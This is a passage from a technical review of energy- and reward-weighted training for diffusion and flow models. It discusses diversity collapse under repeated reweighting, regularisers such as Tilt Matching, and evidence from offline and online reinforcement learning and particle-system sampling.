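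On robot-control tasks, the order reversed. Monte Carlo guidance did best overall, and learned guidance trailed the best method by about 10 points on average. Feng and colleagues attribute this to unstable joint training of two networks. One of the losses they tried is the same as Zhang and colleagues' energy-weighted loss, but the reported score is for the best of several losses, not for energy weighting specifically.

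### Costs and flexibility

Energy weighting adds computation only during training. The sampler runs exactly as it would for an ordinary model, while contrastive energy prediction runs a second network and backpropagates through it at every step. Faster sampling matters for a robot that must act quickly, and Zhang and colleagues measured faster action generation than with Lu and colleagues' method. For control, energy weighting removes only one of the three models that Lu and colleagues train. Zhang and colleagues still need the imitation model and the Q-function, but not the energy network.

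| Method | Extra network | Gradients when sampling | Work for a new energy | Exact target in the ideal case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-weighted training | No | No | Retrain the generator | Yes |
| Contrastive energy prediction | Yes | Of the extra network | Retrain the extra network | Yes, with independent Gaussian noise |
| Classifier guidance | Yes | Of the classifier | Train a new classifier | Only at β = 1 |
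| Classifier-free guidance | No | No, but two model evaluations | Retrain with new labels | Only at β = 1 |
| Diffusion posterior sampling | No | Of the energy and the generator | None | No |
| Monte Carlo guidance | No | No | Score the stored samples | Yes, as their number grows |

Guidance is more flexible when the energy changes often, because one generator can serve many energies, but this flexibility is limited if the target has to stay exact. Zhang and colleagues point out that multiplying a learned ∇Eₜ by 2 does not double β, because it squares the average weight instead of averaging the squared weights. Changing the strength exactly requires a new energy network or one that takes β as an input. Conditioning on β is also the solution for weighted training. Adding the gradients for two energies is generally inexact too, since the intermediate energy of a sum is generally not the sum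 of the intermediate energies.

Guidance also makes better use of the data. At s = 3, a dataset of 10,000 samples has an effective size of about one, so a generator trained from scratch with the weighted loss has very little data from which to learn what realistic samples look like. A guided generator learns this from all 10,000 samples at equal weight. Only the energy network has to fit the unequal labels, though it may fit them badly, and an error in its gradient affects every sampling step. Fine-tuning a pretrained generator with the weighted loss is a compromise, since the generator starts with what it learned from the full dataset.

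Contrastive energy prediction, like weighting, doesn't use the gradient of E, so both methods learn about low energies only from the samples they have. Diffusion posterior sampling can follow the gradient of a physical energy, which gives the direction each atom should move even if the dataset contains no molecule with a well-relaxed structure. The result is no longer a sample from q, but a chemist looking for new stable structures may prefer it.

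## Repeated reweighting and loss of diversity

Raising the strength in small stages keeps the weights fairly even, as long as each stage starts with fresh samples from the newly trained model. Many methods therefore repeat rounds of sampling, weighting and training.

The samples also reach lower energies with each round. If energies under p follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 10,000 samples is on average about 3.85 standard deviations below the mean. One round at s = 1 shifts the distribution down by one standard deviation, so the lowest of the next 10,000 is on average about 4.85 standard deviations below the original mean. Only one sample in 1.6 million from p has an energy that low. This assumes that the network generates new samples, since a network that only copied its training data could never get below the lowest energy in the first dataset.

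### How the strength grows

Let w = exp(−βE) be the unnormalised weight. With perfect training, the first round produces q₁ = p·w/Z₁. The second round draws its samples from q₁ and weights them by w again, which gives q₂ = q₁·w/Z₂ = p·w²/(Z₁Z₂). After N rounds,

q_N(x) = p(x) exp(−NβE(x)) / 𝔼ₚ[exp(−NβE)].

After N rounds the strength is Nβ, so ten rounds at β = 0.1 have the same target as one round at β = 1. In the toy data with β = ln 9, the share of +1 is 90% after one round, 98.8% after two and 99.9% after three. The user's β sets only how fast the strength grows, and the final strength depends on when training stops.

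Repeated reweighting can also push effective weights past the limit that a batch softmax imposes in one round. In the earlier example with 10% low-energy data, batches of 16 couldn't raise the low-energy share above 81.5% at any β. If a second round starts from 81.5%, almost every batch contains a low-energy sample, and at high β the share passes 99.99%.

### Collapse in theory and in practice

Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, prove the growth formula for general weights and then let the number of rounds N go to infinity. If a single output x* has the largest weight, each round multiplies the odds of any other output x against x* by w(x)/w(x*). That factor is below one, so its N-th power goes to zero, and in the limit the model generates only x*.

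In control, this loss of diversity may be welcome, since a robot often needs only one good action per state, and Zhang, Zhang and Gu's iterative algorithm for policies makes use of the growth. For an image generator it is a failure, and a worse one if x* scores highly only because of an error in the reward model.

The proof requires a unique best output, a condition missing from the stated result. Outputs that tie for best keep the proportions they had in p, but exact ties are rare with a learned reward. Suppose a classifier gives two equally good images rewards of 0.99 and 0.98. After 100 rounds at β = 10, the total strength is 1,000, and the odds have shifted toward the first image by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the second nearly disappears even though it is just as good.

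A lowest-energy output must also exist. If the energies follow a normal distribution, which has no minimum, each round lowers the mean by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged. Real energies usually have a minimum, so this can hold only in the early rounds.

The assumption of perfect fitting is the least realistic. Real training usually takes a limited number of gradient steps before it draws new samples, so the strength grows more slowly than Nβ. The theorem also leaves out a loss of diversity caused by finite samples, which occurs even when all samples have the same reward. If a model exactly reproduces its weighted sample, the chance that two outputs differ in a property unrelated to the energy, such as the colour of a cat, is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N_eff in each round. With an effective sample size of 94, as for a batch of 256 at s = 1, about a third of the original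 variety remains after 100 rounds. A network that generalises should lose variety more slowly.

### Keeping the target fixed

The strength grows because each round treats the current model as if it were p. To avoid this, a program can divide by the density of the current model, q_old, and use the weights

w(x) = p(x) exp(−βE(x)) / q_old(x),

up to a constant. The target then stays at strength β in every round.

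Suppose the toy model already generates +1 90% of the time, the correct share for β = ln 9. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for +1 and (0.5/9)/0.1 = 0.56 for −1, and because they are equal, another round changes nothing. If imperfect training had left the share at 80%, the weights would be 0.63 and 0.28, and the target for the next round would still be 90%. Weighting the 90% model's samples by exp(−βE) alone would push the share to 98.8%.

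The obstacle is computing the density, which in a flow model requires integrating the divergence of the velocity along the sample's whole path. Fan and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding for fine-tuning, though some iterative samplers for particle systems do it. Adding up the weighting strengths used so far and stopping at the intended total takes less computation, but it doesn't correct for earlier rounds in which the model missed its target.

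### A penalty on changes in velocity

Fan and colleagues let the strength of the weighting grow but try to limit the Wasserstein-2 distance between the fine-tuned and pretrained models. This is the smallest root-mean-square distance that samples from one model would have to move to become samples from the other. They can't compute it directly, so they bound it.

Start both samplers from the same noise. The gap between their two paths grows for two reasons: the velocity fields differ, and the paths have reached different places. If L limits how fast the pretrained velocity changes from place to place, the second effect can multiply the gap by at most e^L over the whole run. The pairs of finished samples provide one way of moving one distribution onto the other, and the best way can't be longer. Hence

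W₂² ≤ e^(2L) ∫₀¹ 𝔼‖v(xₜ, t) − v_pre(xₜ, t)‖² dt,

where v_pre is the pretrained velocity and xₜ follows the fine-tuned model. The factor e^(2L) can be enormous (about 22,000 for L = 5), so the bound explains why similar velocities give similar outputs but says little about the actual distance. The training loss keeps the integral and replaces the factor with an adjustable coefficient κ (α in the paper):

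𝔼[ w(x₀) ‖v(xₜ, t) − uₜ(xₜ | x₀)‖² + κ ‖v(xₜ, t) − v_pre(xₜ, t)‖² ],

with x₀ drawn from the current model.

For the resulting distribution, Fan and colleagues give a closed form in which each round multiplies the density by w(x) and by another exponential factor that shrinks as the velocities behind x move away from the pretrained ones. This formula rests on an analogy. They assume that training makes samples with a high loss exponentially rarer, as high-energy states are in physics, and that the flow-matching part of the loss is negligible. Minimising the loss at one noised point gives something else:

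v = (w̄ v_w + κ v_pre) / (w̄ + κ),

where w̄ is the average weight at that point and v_w the velocity that reweighting alone would produce. The best velocity is an average of the reweighted and pretrained ones, and in general it doesn't generate a tilted distribution.

The average still explains why the penalty prevents full collapse. If all samples were alike, reweighting would change nothing and the penalty would pull the model back towards the pretrained one, so training can't settle on a fully collapsed model for any κ above zero. A larger κ keeps the final model closer to the pretrained one but lowers its reward.

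It also shows that the effect of a given κ depends on the size of the rewards. For their largest experiments, Fan and colleagues set β = 0.1 and κ = 1 and used raw scores from CLIP, a network that rates how well an image matches a text, as rewards. With scores around 30, w is about e³ ≈ 20, so the penalty has about a twentieth of the total weight. Subtracting 30 from every score, which would be harmless without a penalty, would raise that share to about half.

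### Experiments with the penalty

The first task was to make a generator of handwritten digits produce only even ones. The reward was a classifier's probability of "even" minus its probability of "odd", so the maximum was 1, and training came close to it at several strengths. At β = 10 without a penalty, the digits became nearly uniform. Raising κ to 0.8 restored variety while reducing the reward only slightly. Fan and colleagues showed this with sample images and didn't measure diversity. All even digits should receive the same maximum reward, so the loss of variety must come from small differences in the classifier's output or from training itself.

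The second task rewarded a model trained on CIFAR-10 for images that compress well as JPEG files. As κ rose from 0 to 1 at β = 1, the final reward fell and the model stayed closer to the original. This is the expected trade-off, but the distance was estimated with the same bound that the penalty uses, so the result partly shows only that training with the penalty reduces the penalty.

For text-to-image alignment, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3, a large flow-matching model, by training a small set of added parameters. An ablation with the prompt "a cat in the sky" compared their method with RAFT and ReFT, two other reward-based methods, in versions that train on the model's own samples. They measured diversity as the mean distance between the CLIP representations of pairs of images, and averaged the scores over 64 samples. The pretrained model had a CLIP score of 28.69 and a diversity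 of 4.78.

| Method | CLIP score, no penalty | CLIP score, penalty | Diversity, no penalty | Diversity, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted flow matching | 33.63 | 35.46 | 3.47 | 4.21 |
| RAFT | 29.30 | 30.88 | 2.05 | 2.81 |
| ReFT | 29.32 | 32.03 | 3.26 | 3.63 |

In Fan and colleagues' experiments, reward-weighted flow matching kept 73% of the original diversity without a penalty and 88% with it. A collapsed model would have a diversity of zero, so by their own measure the loss was partial. They nevertheless call the images from the runs without a penalty nearly identical and take those runs as confirmation of the collapse theorem.

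The penalty also raised the CLIP score of all three methods, although restraining training should lower the reward. The penalty may protect the model from damage by its own flawed samples, or the unpenalised runs may have trained past their best point. The results have no error bars, and the reward, the score and the diversity measure all relied on CLIP, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

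### Other brakes

A penalty can refer to the pretrained model or to the model from the previous round. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, write many fine-tuning methods as one loss with a separate term for each. The two have different effects, which a small calculation makes clear. Let each round maximise

𝔼ᵨ[−E] − A·KL(ρ‖p) − C·KL(ρ‖q_old).

If q_old is p tilted with strength b, the solution is p tilted with strength (1 + Cb)/(A + C). For A = C = 1, the strengths over successive rounds are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, approaching 1. For any positive A, they approach 1/A, whatever C is. With A = 0 and C = 1, they are 1, 2, 3 and so on, so an anchor to the previous model alone slows this growth but does not limit it. Fan and colleagues show that a plain round of exponential reweighting is the solution with A = 0.

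Mixing original data into every round also limits the loss of diversity. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) studies models trained on images that users of earlier models picked as their favourites. It proves that repeated retraining on such images alone maximises the expected reward, and that retraining can be stable if each round includes a positive fraction of real data. According to *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), the average of exp(reward) rises above its value in the real data even with real data mixed in.

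If a fraction m of each round's data comes from p, every kind of output keeps at least m times its original probability. This prevents collapse but also preserves unwanted outputs. In the toy data with m = 0.2 and β = ln 9, the share of +1 settles at 88.9%, and no β could raise it above 90%.

Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, object that a velocity penalty acts on the route rather than the result. It penalises a change in the velocities even if the finished samples have the same distribution as before. They keep a velocity penalty for stability and add to each sample's reward a term that depends on what else the model currently generates. One version is

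(average distance from x to the model's other samples) − (average distance from x to pretrained samples).

The first part rewards samples that differ from the rest, and the second keeps them near the original distribution. The formula is the derivative of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard distance between distributions, so following it reduces that distance. In the toy data, if a fraction f of the samples are +1, a sample at −1 gets a bonus of 4f − 2 relative to one at +1. At f = 0.75 the bonus is 1. With a coefficient of 1, this cancels the difference in energy, so repeated rounds would settle with 75% of the samples at +1 instead of 100%.

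A second version uses DreamSim, a network trained to judge image similarity as people do, and rewards each sample for differing from the others, without pulling the model towards its pretrained version. Passaro and colleagues added both versions to RAM, which trains on the model's own samples and weights each by how far its reward exceeds the average for the same prompt. These weights are linear rather than exponential, so the experiment tests these additions but not energy weighting itself.

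They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, a test of prompts that combine objects and attributes, and on text rendering (OCR). They compared models when each first reached the same reward, which is fairer than comparing them after equal training time. Drift is the Fréchet distance between 64 images per prompt from the fine-tuned model and 64 from the pretrained model, and diversity is the mean DreamSim distance between pairs of images. The figures are means over three runs, and the rows for the velocity penalty show the strongest setting that reached the reward in all three.

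| Task and reward | Brake | Drift | Diversity | Diversity before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, 0.96 | Velocity penalty | 119.9 | 0.174 | 0.302 |
| GenEval, 0.96 | With MMD | 110.8 | 0.196 | 0.302 |
| GenEval, 0.96 | With DreamSim | 114.5 | 0.225 | 0.302 |
| OCR, 0.96 | Velocity penalty | 136.8 | 0.192 | 0.258 |
| OCR, 0.96 | With MMD | 124.9 | 0.197 | 0.258 |
| OCR, 0.96 | With DreamSim | 136.1 | 0.224 | 0.258 |

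Strengthening the velocity penalty wasn't a substitute for the added rewards. On GenEval, raising its coefficient from 2 to 3 lowered the highest reward reached in all runs from 0.96 to 0.95, and at 4 the model no longer reached 0.95. The added rewards made each training step take 3–9% longer. They reduced the loss of diversity but didn't prevent it, and even the best GenEval model kept only three quarters of the original variety.

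### Tilt Matching

Potaptchik, Lee and Albergo (2025), in *Tilt Matching for Scalable Sampling and Fine-Tuning*, control the growth by choosing the final strength in advance and approaching it in small steps. They start from a formula for how the best velocity changes with β:

∂v(x, t)/∂β = −Cov(uₜ(x | x₀), E(x₀) | xₜ = x).

The covariance is taken over the clean samples that could have produced the noised point, at the current strength. In the toy data, it is 1 at the noised value 0 when t = 0.5 and β = 0. A step of 0.1 should therefore change the velocity from 0 to about −0.1, and the exact value is −0.0999.

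Their main algorithm avoids even this small error. To raise the strength by h, it draws samples from the current model and trains the new velocity v towards

v_old(xₜ, t) + (exp(−hE(x₀)) − 1) (uₜ(xₜ | x₀) − v(xₜ, t)),

treating the v inside the target as a constant. If the old model is exact, the solution is the correct tilted velocity for a step of any size. The method needs neither gradients of the energy nor densities.

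Energy-weighted flow matching has the same solution as Tilt Matching, and Potaptchik and colleagues show that the two losses belong to the same family. With the weighted loss, however, the model has to relearn the whole velocity from individual values of uₜ, which scatter widely around their mean. In Tilt Matching, the old velocity makes up most of the target, and the noisy part is multiplied by a factor close to zero when h is small. They prove that Tilt Matching's gradient has lower variance when h is small enough.

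The saving depends on an accurate old velocity, because any error in it enters the next target. Potaptchik and colleagues acknowledge that errors can compound over the steps. They suggest correcting them with importance weights or, if the target density is known up to a constant, with a few steps of a Markov chain whose stationary distribution is the target.

They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward, a model of human preferences, as the reward. They compared it with Adjoint Matching, which uses the reward's gradient.

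| Method | Strength | ImageReward | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0 | 0.187 | 0.385 |
| Tilt Matching | 1 | 0.447 | 0.338 |
| Adjoint Matching | 1 | 0.217 | 0.383 |
| Adjoint Matching | 100 | 0.787 | 0.336 |

Potaptchik and colleagues stress that Tilt Matching makes good progress without multiplying the reward. But Tilt Matching and Adjoint Matching have the same target at strength 1, and their results differ widely, so at least one of them didn't reach it. At nearly equal diversity, Adjoint Matching reached a much higher reward. The table therefore doesn't show that small steps preserve more diversity.

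The results are stronger on particle systems, where the method cooled samples from a high temperature to the target temperature. For 13 particles with Lennard-Jones forces (repulsion at short range, attraction further out), the effective fraction was 51%, compared with 23% for the best competitor with a reported value. The error in the distribution of energies was 0.88, compared with 1.99 for the next best method. For 55 particles, the method's lead on this error was small, at 26.4 compared with 28.1.

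Bobrin and colleagues argue for a single round instead, with weights computed once on samples from the pretrained model. They compared the approaches on two-dimensional data forming two rings, with similar rewards near each ring. The objective was to improve the worst fifth of outcomes. Tilt Matching covered both rings but concentrated on particular arcs. Another iterative method missed one ring, and the single weighted fit came closest to the numerically computed target. Like the earlier two-dimensional tests, though, this one provides little evidence about targets with energies far below those in the bank.

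## Evidence from reinforcement learning policies

In control tasks, a diffusion or flow model proposes actions for the current state. The energy of an action is minus its Q-value, so weighting should make the model propose actions with high expected reward more often. Zhang and colleagues tested this in offline reinforcement learning, where the program learns from a fixed log of states, actions and rewards and can't try out actions of its own. In each state s, the target is

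π(a | s) ∝ μ(a | s) exp(βQ(s, a)),

where μ is the behaviour policy, which produced the logged actions. Staying close to μ is important here because the Q-function is also learned from the log, and nothing in the log corrects its errors about actions that μ never took.

### Q-weighted iterative policy optimisation

Zhang and colleagues call their algorithm Q-weighted iterative policy optimisation (QIPO). It works as follows:

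1. Train a diffusion or flow model to imitate the logged actions, with the ordinary unweighted loss.
2. Train the Q-function. For each logged step, the training target is the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. To estimate that value, sample actions for the next state from the imitation model and average their Q-values with softmax weights.
3. For each state, sample 16 actions from the current policy, add the logged action, and compute a softmax of βQ over all 17.
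4. Train the policy with these weights for ten epochs, then return to step 3 and sample new actions from the improved policy.

Step 2 considers only actions that the imitation model can produce, so the Q-function does not build on unfounded value estimates for actions far from the logged data. The Q-function then stays fixed during steps 3 and 4. The main experiments use β = 3 and train the policy for 100 epochs, so the algorithm draws ten sets of actions. The strength adds up over rounds, so it nominally rises from 3 to 30.

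After the first round, the policy does not follow this growing tilt exactly, although Zhang and colleagues state that it does. One action in each set of 17 still comes from the log, while the other 16 come from the new policy. The logged action keeps a trace of the original behaviour in every round and slows the growth of the tilt.

### Results on D4RL

D4RL is a standard collection of logged data from simulated robots. Nine of the tasks used here are locomotion tasks, in which three robots learn to run from logs of differing quality. In the other six, called AntMaze, a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze and gets a reward only on arrival. Scores are scaled so that random behaviour gets about 0 and expert behaviour about 100. Zhang and colleagues ran each task with eight random seeds.

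| Method | Locomotion average | AntMaze average | Hardest maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| QIPO, diffusion | 86.2 | 77.3 | 40.5 ± 20.4 |
| QIPO, flow matching | 86.3 | 72.0 | 32.1 ± 23.2 |
| QGPO | 86.6 | 78.3 | 64.8 |
| SRPO | 87.1 | 73.6 | 53.6 |
| IDQL | 82.1 | 79.1 | 67.9 |
| Diffusion-QL | 88.0 | 69.6 | 56.6 |

QGPO applies contrastive energy prediction to control. It has the same kind of target as QIPO but reaches it by guidance. SRPO uses a diffusion model to keep a separate policy near the data. IDQL picks among samples from an imitation model, and Diffusion-QL backpropagates the gradient of the Q-value through the sampler.

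On locomotion, both versions of QIPO average slightly below QGPO, SRPO and Diffusion-QL, so the averages don't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that both versions consistently outperform the baselines in various tasks. The spread between seeds implies standard errors of about 0.4 points for the diffusion version's average and 1.2 for the flow version's, so the gap to QGPO is too small to be meaningful. The diffusion version beats QGPO on seven of the 15 tasks and loses on eight. One of the two versions has the top score on seven tasks in the main comparison, and on five when the additional baselines in the appendix are included.

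The AntMaze results are weaker than the printed averages suggest. The six scores for the diffusion version average 75.6, not the printed 77.3, and those for the flow version average 70.6, not 72.0. Most of the diffusion version's shortfall against QGPO comes from the hardest maze, where it scores 24 points lower, a gap more than three times the standard error of its score. The large standard deviations mean that some training runs found the goal much more often than others. The flow version's score also varied widely on the other dataset for the large maze, at 55.5 ± 29.4. Zhang and colleagues read the training curves as showing that both versions learned the behaviour policy during the warm-up, so poor imitation is an unlikely cause.

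Even these scores are optimistic. Zhang and colleagues evaluated the policy every five epochs and reported the best result from the 100 epochs. If 20 independent evaluations differed only by chance, the best would on average be 1.9 standard deviations above the true score. Picking the best epoch also picks a strength, which grows during training, and Zhang and colleagues compare this to tuning the guidance strength in QGPO. Picking the epoch this way would be impossible with only logged data, because every evaluation requires running the policy in the environment. They don't state whether the other methods' scores were selected in the same way.

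QIPO's clearest win is over Guided Flows, which applies classifier-free guidance to flow models. The flow version of QIPO beats it on eight of the nine locomotion tasks, averaging 86.3 against 79.4. This fits the theory that classifier-free guidance does not produce the tilted target distribution at strengths other than 1, although other differences between the two systems may contribute.

On D4RL, a policy trained with energy weights performs about as well as one guided by an extra network, and worse on the hardest maze, but it acts faster. With the same network architecture, generating an action took 75 milliseconds with QGPO, 56 with the diffusion version of QIPO and 27 with the flow version. The 19-millisecond reduction from QGPO to the diffusion version comes from dropping the energy network and its gradient. The further reduction with the flow version comes from the straight flow-matching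 path rather than the weighting itself.

### How sensitive the algorithm is to its settings

Raising β from 3 to 10 in the diffusion version increased the locomotion average from 86.2 to 86.8 and the AntMaze average to 80.8, higher than any rival's. These runs used only three seeds, and Zhang and colleagues left them out of the ranking. They call the algorithm robust to β because the iterations increase the strength anyway. The averages fit that claim better than the scores on individual mazes do. The score on the hardest maze rose from 40.5 to 59.0, while the score on the other large-maze dataset fell from 73.3 to 62.7. β also sets the softmax used to train the Q-function, so changing it may change the energies as well as how strongly the policy follows them.

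They also varied how often the algorithm renews its actions, from every five epochs to every 50, and shorter periods generally worked better. Their explanation is that the networks for these tasks are easy to train, so a few epochs per action set are enough. But renewing more often also increases the nominal strength of the tilt. At β = 3, the final nominal strength is 6 with renewal every 50 epochs and 60 with renewal every five, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of fresh actions from that of a stronger tilt. Renewal also lets later rounds favour rare good actions, which may be why larger action sets helped only slightly.

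### Learning while acting

In online reinforcement learning, the agent collects its own data, alternating between acting and updating its Q-function and policy. Overrating an action does less lasting harm than it would offline, because the agent will try the action and observe the real reward. But weighting is harder because there is no log of competent behaviour to draw actions from, and because the Q-function changes with every update, so old weights soon go out of date. If the gaps between Q-values widen as the agent learns, the same β also tilts the policy more strongly.

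Most of the online methods below follow the maximum-entropy approach, which rewards the policy for varied actions as well as for returns. In each state, the target is proportional to exp(βQ). This is a tilted distribution in which p is uniform over the allowed actions and 1/β is the weight given to variety.

Ding, Hu and colleagues introduced an early method, Q-weighted variational policy optimisation, in 2024. It treats online learning as a series of short offline problems and trains on stored states with a weighted denoising loss. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the weight is the Q-value itself, not its exponential. Such a weight has to be positive, and it depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. For example, Q-values of 1 and 2 give one action twice the weight of the other, but adding 100 to both makes the weights almost equal. Normalised exponential weights would not change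 under the same shift.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Diffusion Actor-Critic*, found a way to use exponential weights without any samples of good actions. Instead of adding noise to a clean action, they start from a noised action xₜ, draw some noise ε, and work out which clean action would have led there:

x₀ = (xₜ − σₜε)/αₜ.

The method then weights the squared error of the predicted score by exp(βQ(s, x₀)). When p is uniform and the actions are unbounded, the candidates produced this way follow exactly the distribution of clean actions given xₜ, so the weighted average is correct for the target distribution. The noised actions can come from any distribution that covers the target's, because the best prediction at a point doesn't depend on how often that point appears in training. Later papers call the method reweighted score matching.

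Their theorem uses the unnormalised exponential, so with a real network, states with high Q-values would dominate training. *Reverse Flow Matching* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) groups the method with those that normalise the weights over a set of noise samples. Ma and colleagues report that their method outperforms recent online diffusion-policy methods on most tasks in MuJoCo, a standard robot simulator, and improves on soft actor-critic by more than 120% on complex robots such as Humanoid and Ant. Soft actor-critic is an unweighted method whose policy is a single bell curve, so this gain may come from the more flexible policy as much as from the weights.

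The candidates are a weak point at high noise because few of them may be valid actions. On the straight path at t = 0.9, they scatter around xₜ/αₜ with a standard deviation of 9. If xₜ is 0 and each action coordinate must lie between −1 and 1, 9% of candidates are valid with one-coordinate actions, and about one in two million with six-coordinate actions.

### Adding the gradient of the Q-function

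A weighted average of candidate actions cannot fall outside the range of the candidates drawn. Suppose Q(a) = a, β = 2, actions are unbounded, and the noised action is 0.5 at t = 0.5. The candidates then follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and tilting moves the mean to 3. If a program draws the candidates 0, 1 and 2, their softmax-weighted average is 1.85, and no weighting of these three could exceed 2.

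The gradient of Q supplies the missing information. For Gaussian noise and a uniform p, the average noise behind a point under the target is

𝔼_q[ε | xₜ] = −β (σₜ/αₜ) 𝔼_q[∇Q(s, x₀) | xₜ].

In the example, the gradient is 1 everywhere, so the average noise is −2 and the predicted action is 3. This prediction is exact even with one candidate. Li and colleagues showed that earlier methods fall into two families that estimate the same quantity, one with a weighted average of the noise and the other with a weighted average of the gradients. They combine the two averages in the proportions that minimise the variance. Gradients are most useful at low noise, because the factor σₜ/αₜ amplifies their variation when the noise is strong.

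The method computes a separate softmax over K noise samples for every noised point and trains a flow policy towards the resulting average. This keeps the weights up to date with the Q-function, but each average has the usual bias of a softmax over few samples. To keep actions within their limits, the policy generates an unbounded number u and outputs tanh(u), which lies between −1 and 1. The weights then need an extra factor of 1 − tanh²(u) for each coordinate. Without it, Z would be infinite, because unbounded ranges of u give almost the same action.

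On eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with five seeds each, Li and colleagues found that only their method performed well on every task, while each of the others did very badly on at least some. Their method used ten sampling steps, and the diffusion policies used 20. The other methods included soft actor-critic and Q-score matching, which use no exponential weights, but also Ding, Hu and colleagues' method and MaxEntDP, which uses the same weighted noise average as Ma and colleagues' method. The results therefore favour combining weights with gradients, but they don't show that weights alone are more reliable than unweighted training.

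### Weighting imagined outcomes

*Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses weights on a larger scale. The policy generates a short sequence of actions. A world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond, simulates each candidate sequence, and a softmax over the predicted returns gives the weights. The weighting happens only during training, so the finished policy doesn't have to search before it acts.

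To keep the policy near the stored behaviour, the method trains another network to estimate log μ up to a constant and adds η times this estimate to the return. If κ is the softmax temperature, the target becomes μ^(η/κ) exp(return/κ). Only η = κ gives the tilted distribution used elsewhere. A smaller η gives past behaviour less influence on the policy, and η = 0 removes that influence from the target.

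Across 121 control tasks, the method matched or beat TD-MPC2, which uses a world model but searches for actions with a planner. In an offline test of 21-million-parameter models on 80 tasks, its score was steady for η between 0.3 and 1 but fell below 70 at η = 5, where it mostly copied the data. Cheng and colleagues attribute much of their success to this anchor to the data, but it can't explain the whole advantage, because the method still scored 75.3 at η = 0, against 57.1 for TD-MPC2. The lead narrowed as the models grew, probably because a more accurate world model helps the planner too. Using more samples in the softmax improved results on the tasks tested, as one would expect if small softmaxes distort the target.

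### A rival without weights

Blessing, Celik and Neumann (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Fixed-Point Flow Matching*, drop the weights, arguing that exponential weights vary too much and make training unstable. Their method generates clean actions with the current policy, computes the gradient of Q at each one, adds noise to the actions, and trains the velocity towards a value calculated from the gradient. The formula is the gradient identity above, except that it averages over the current policy's actions instead of the samples from the target that the identity requires. When the policy should stay close to a pretrained one, the method adds the pretrained policy's score to the gradient.

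Blessing and colleagues prove that this update leaves the policy unchanged if it already matches the target, so the target is a fixed point of the procedure. They do not prove that training reaches the target from another starting point. The weighted loss, by contrast, has its minimum at the target distribution wherever training starts, but only with enough samples to estimate the weighted averages.

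The researchers tested the method on 50 tasks in which a policy first learns from logged data and then continues learning online. After the offline phase, the method succeeded in 63% of attempts, compared with 68% for the best alternative. They had deliberately kept the policy close to the data while the Q-function was unreliable. After the online phase, the method reached 95%, and the next best reached 93%. The largest gain was on a maze task for a humanoid robot, with 99% against 76%. On a further 24 tasks learned online from scratch, the method performed about as well as the best methods on the simpler robots and learned faster on the humanoids.

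This is good evidence that a flow policy can learn well without exponential weights, but it doesn't directly test the argument against them. The main comparisons omit the three weighted methods that Blessing and colleagues criticise for instability. Their own method also requires a Q-function with accurate gradients, while the simplest weighted methods need only the Q-function's values.

### What returns don't measure

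These control benchmarks all score a policy by its return or success rate, but the tilted distribution isn't the policy with the highest return. If two actions are equally common in the logged data and have Q-values of 1 and 0, the tilted distribution at β = 3 gives the better action a probability of 95%. A policy that always chooses that action gets a higher return than the tilted distribution, even though it doesn't match it. If both actions have the same Q-value, every mixture of them gets the same return, so a policy that never chooses one of them scores as well as one that matches the tilted distribution.

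The way actions are selected can also hide errors in a policy. Li and colleagues generate several candidate actions at each step and execute the one with the highest Q-value. If a policy proposes a good action only 30% of the time, 97% of sets of ten candidates will still include at least one, so the policy can get a high return even if it generates actions in the wrong proportions.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues compared samples with a known target, a two-dimensional distribution shaped like two crescents. With the same number of candidates per estimate, their method came closer to the target on three measures of distance than a method that averaged only noise and one that averaged only gradients. It also used 20 sampling steps, while the others used 100. But the candidates came from a mixture of Gaussians that they had first fitted to the target. In the control tasks, the candidates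 come from plain Gaussian noise, which makes accurate averages harder to get.

In the control tasks, Cheng and colleagues measured the average log-ratio between the probability of an executed action under their policy and under the stored behaviour. This drift was smaller and steadier than for TD-MPC2 and approached zero after a million steps. However, it measures the distance from μ, not from the tilted target. In an online run, the stored behaviour also comes from earlier versions of the same policy, so a drift near zero may only mean that the policy has almost stopped changing.

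## Evidence from molecules and particle systems

Tests on simulated particles can show whether a sampler generates configurations in the right proportions, which high returns can't show for a policy's actions. The energy is a known formula, so it has no estimation error, and the target is the Boltzmann distribution exp(−E(x)/T)/Z, where T is the temperature. The sampler's output can be compared with samples from a separate long Markov chain, which moves the particles in small random steps and accepts or rejects each step according to the energy. *Neural Transport Nested Sampling* (2026) describes a shared collection of such reference samples, with 10,000 test configurations for each of the three particle systems below. The chain can itself get stuck in one arrangement for a long time, which makes the comparison less reliable.

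### Training without data

Dern and colleagues start with no dataset at all, so there is no data distribution p to tilt. A proposal with known density μ supplies the configurations, and each gets the weight exp(−E(x)/T)/μ(x). They tested three versions:

- The fixed version draws every configuration from a simple distribution, such as a standard Gaussian.
- The iterative version starts in the same way but then uses the current model as the proposal. Because the weights divide by the model's density, the target stays the same from round to round.
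- The annealed version also uses the current model, but starts at T = 10 and cools to T = 1 over the first 100 epochs, in steps of about 5%.

The last two need the density of a flow model, which is slow to compute exactly, so Dern and colleagues estimate it with random probes. Noise in this estimate makes the weights less equal. If the error in the logarithm of the density is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the noise multiplies the effective fraction by exp(−s²), the same factor as for normally distributed energies. Because of this noise, even a model that matched the target perfectly could have very unequal weights.

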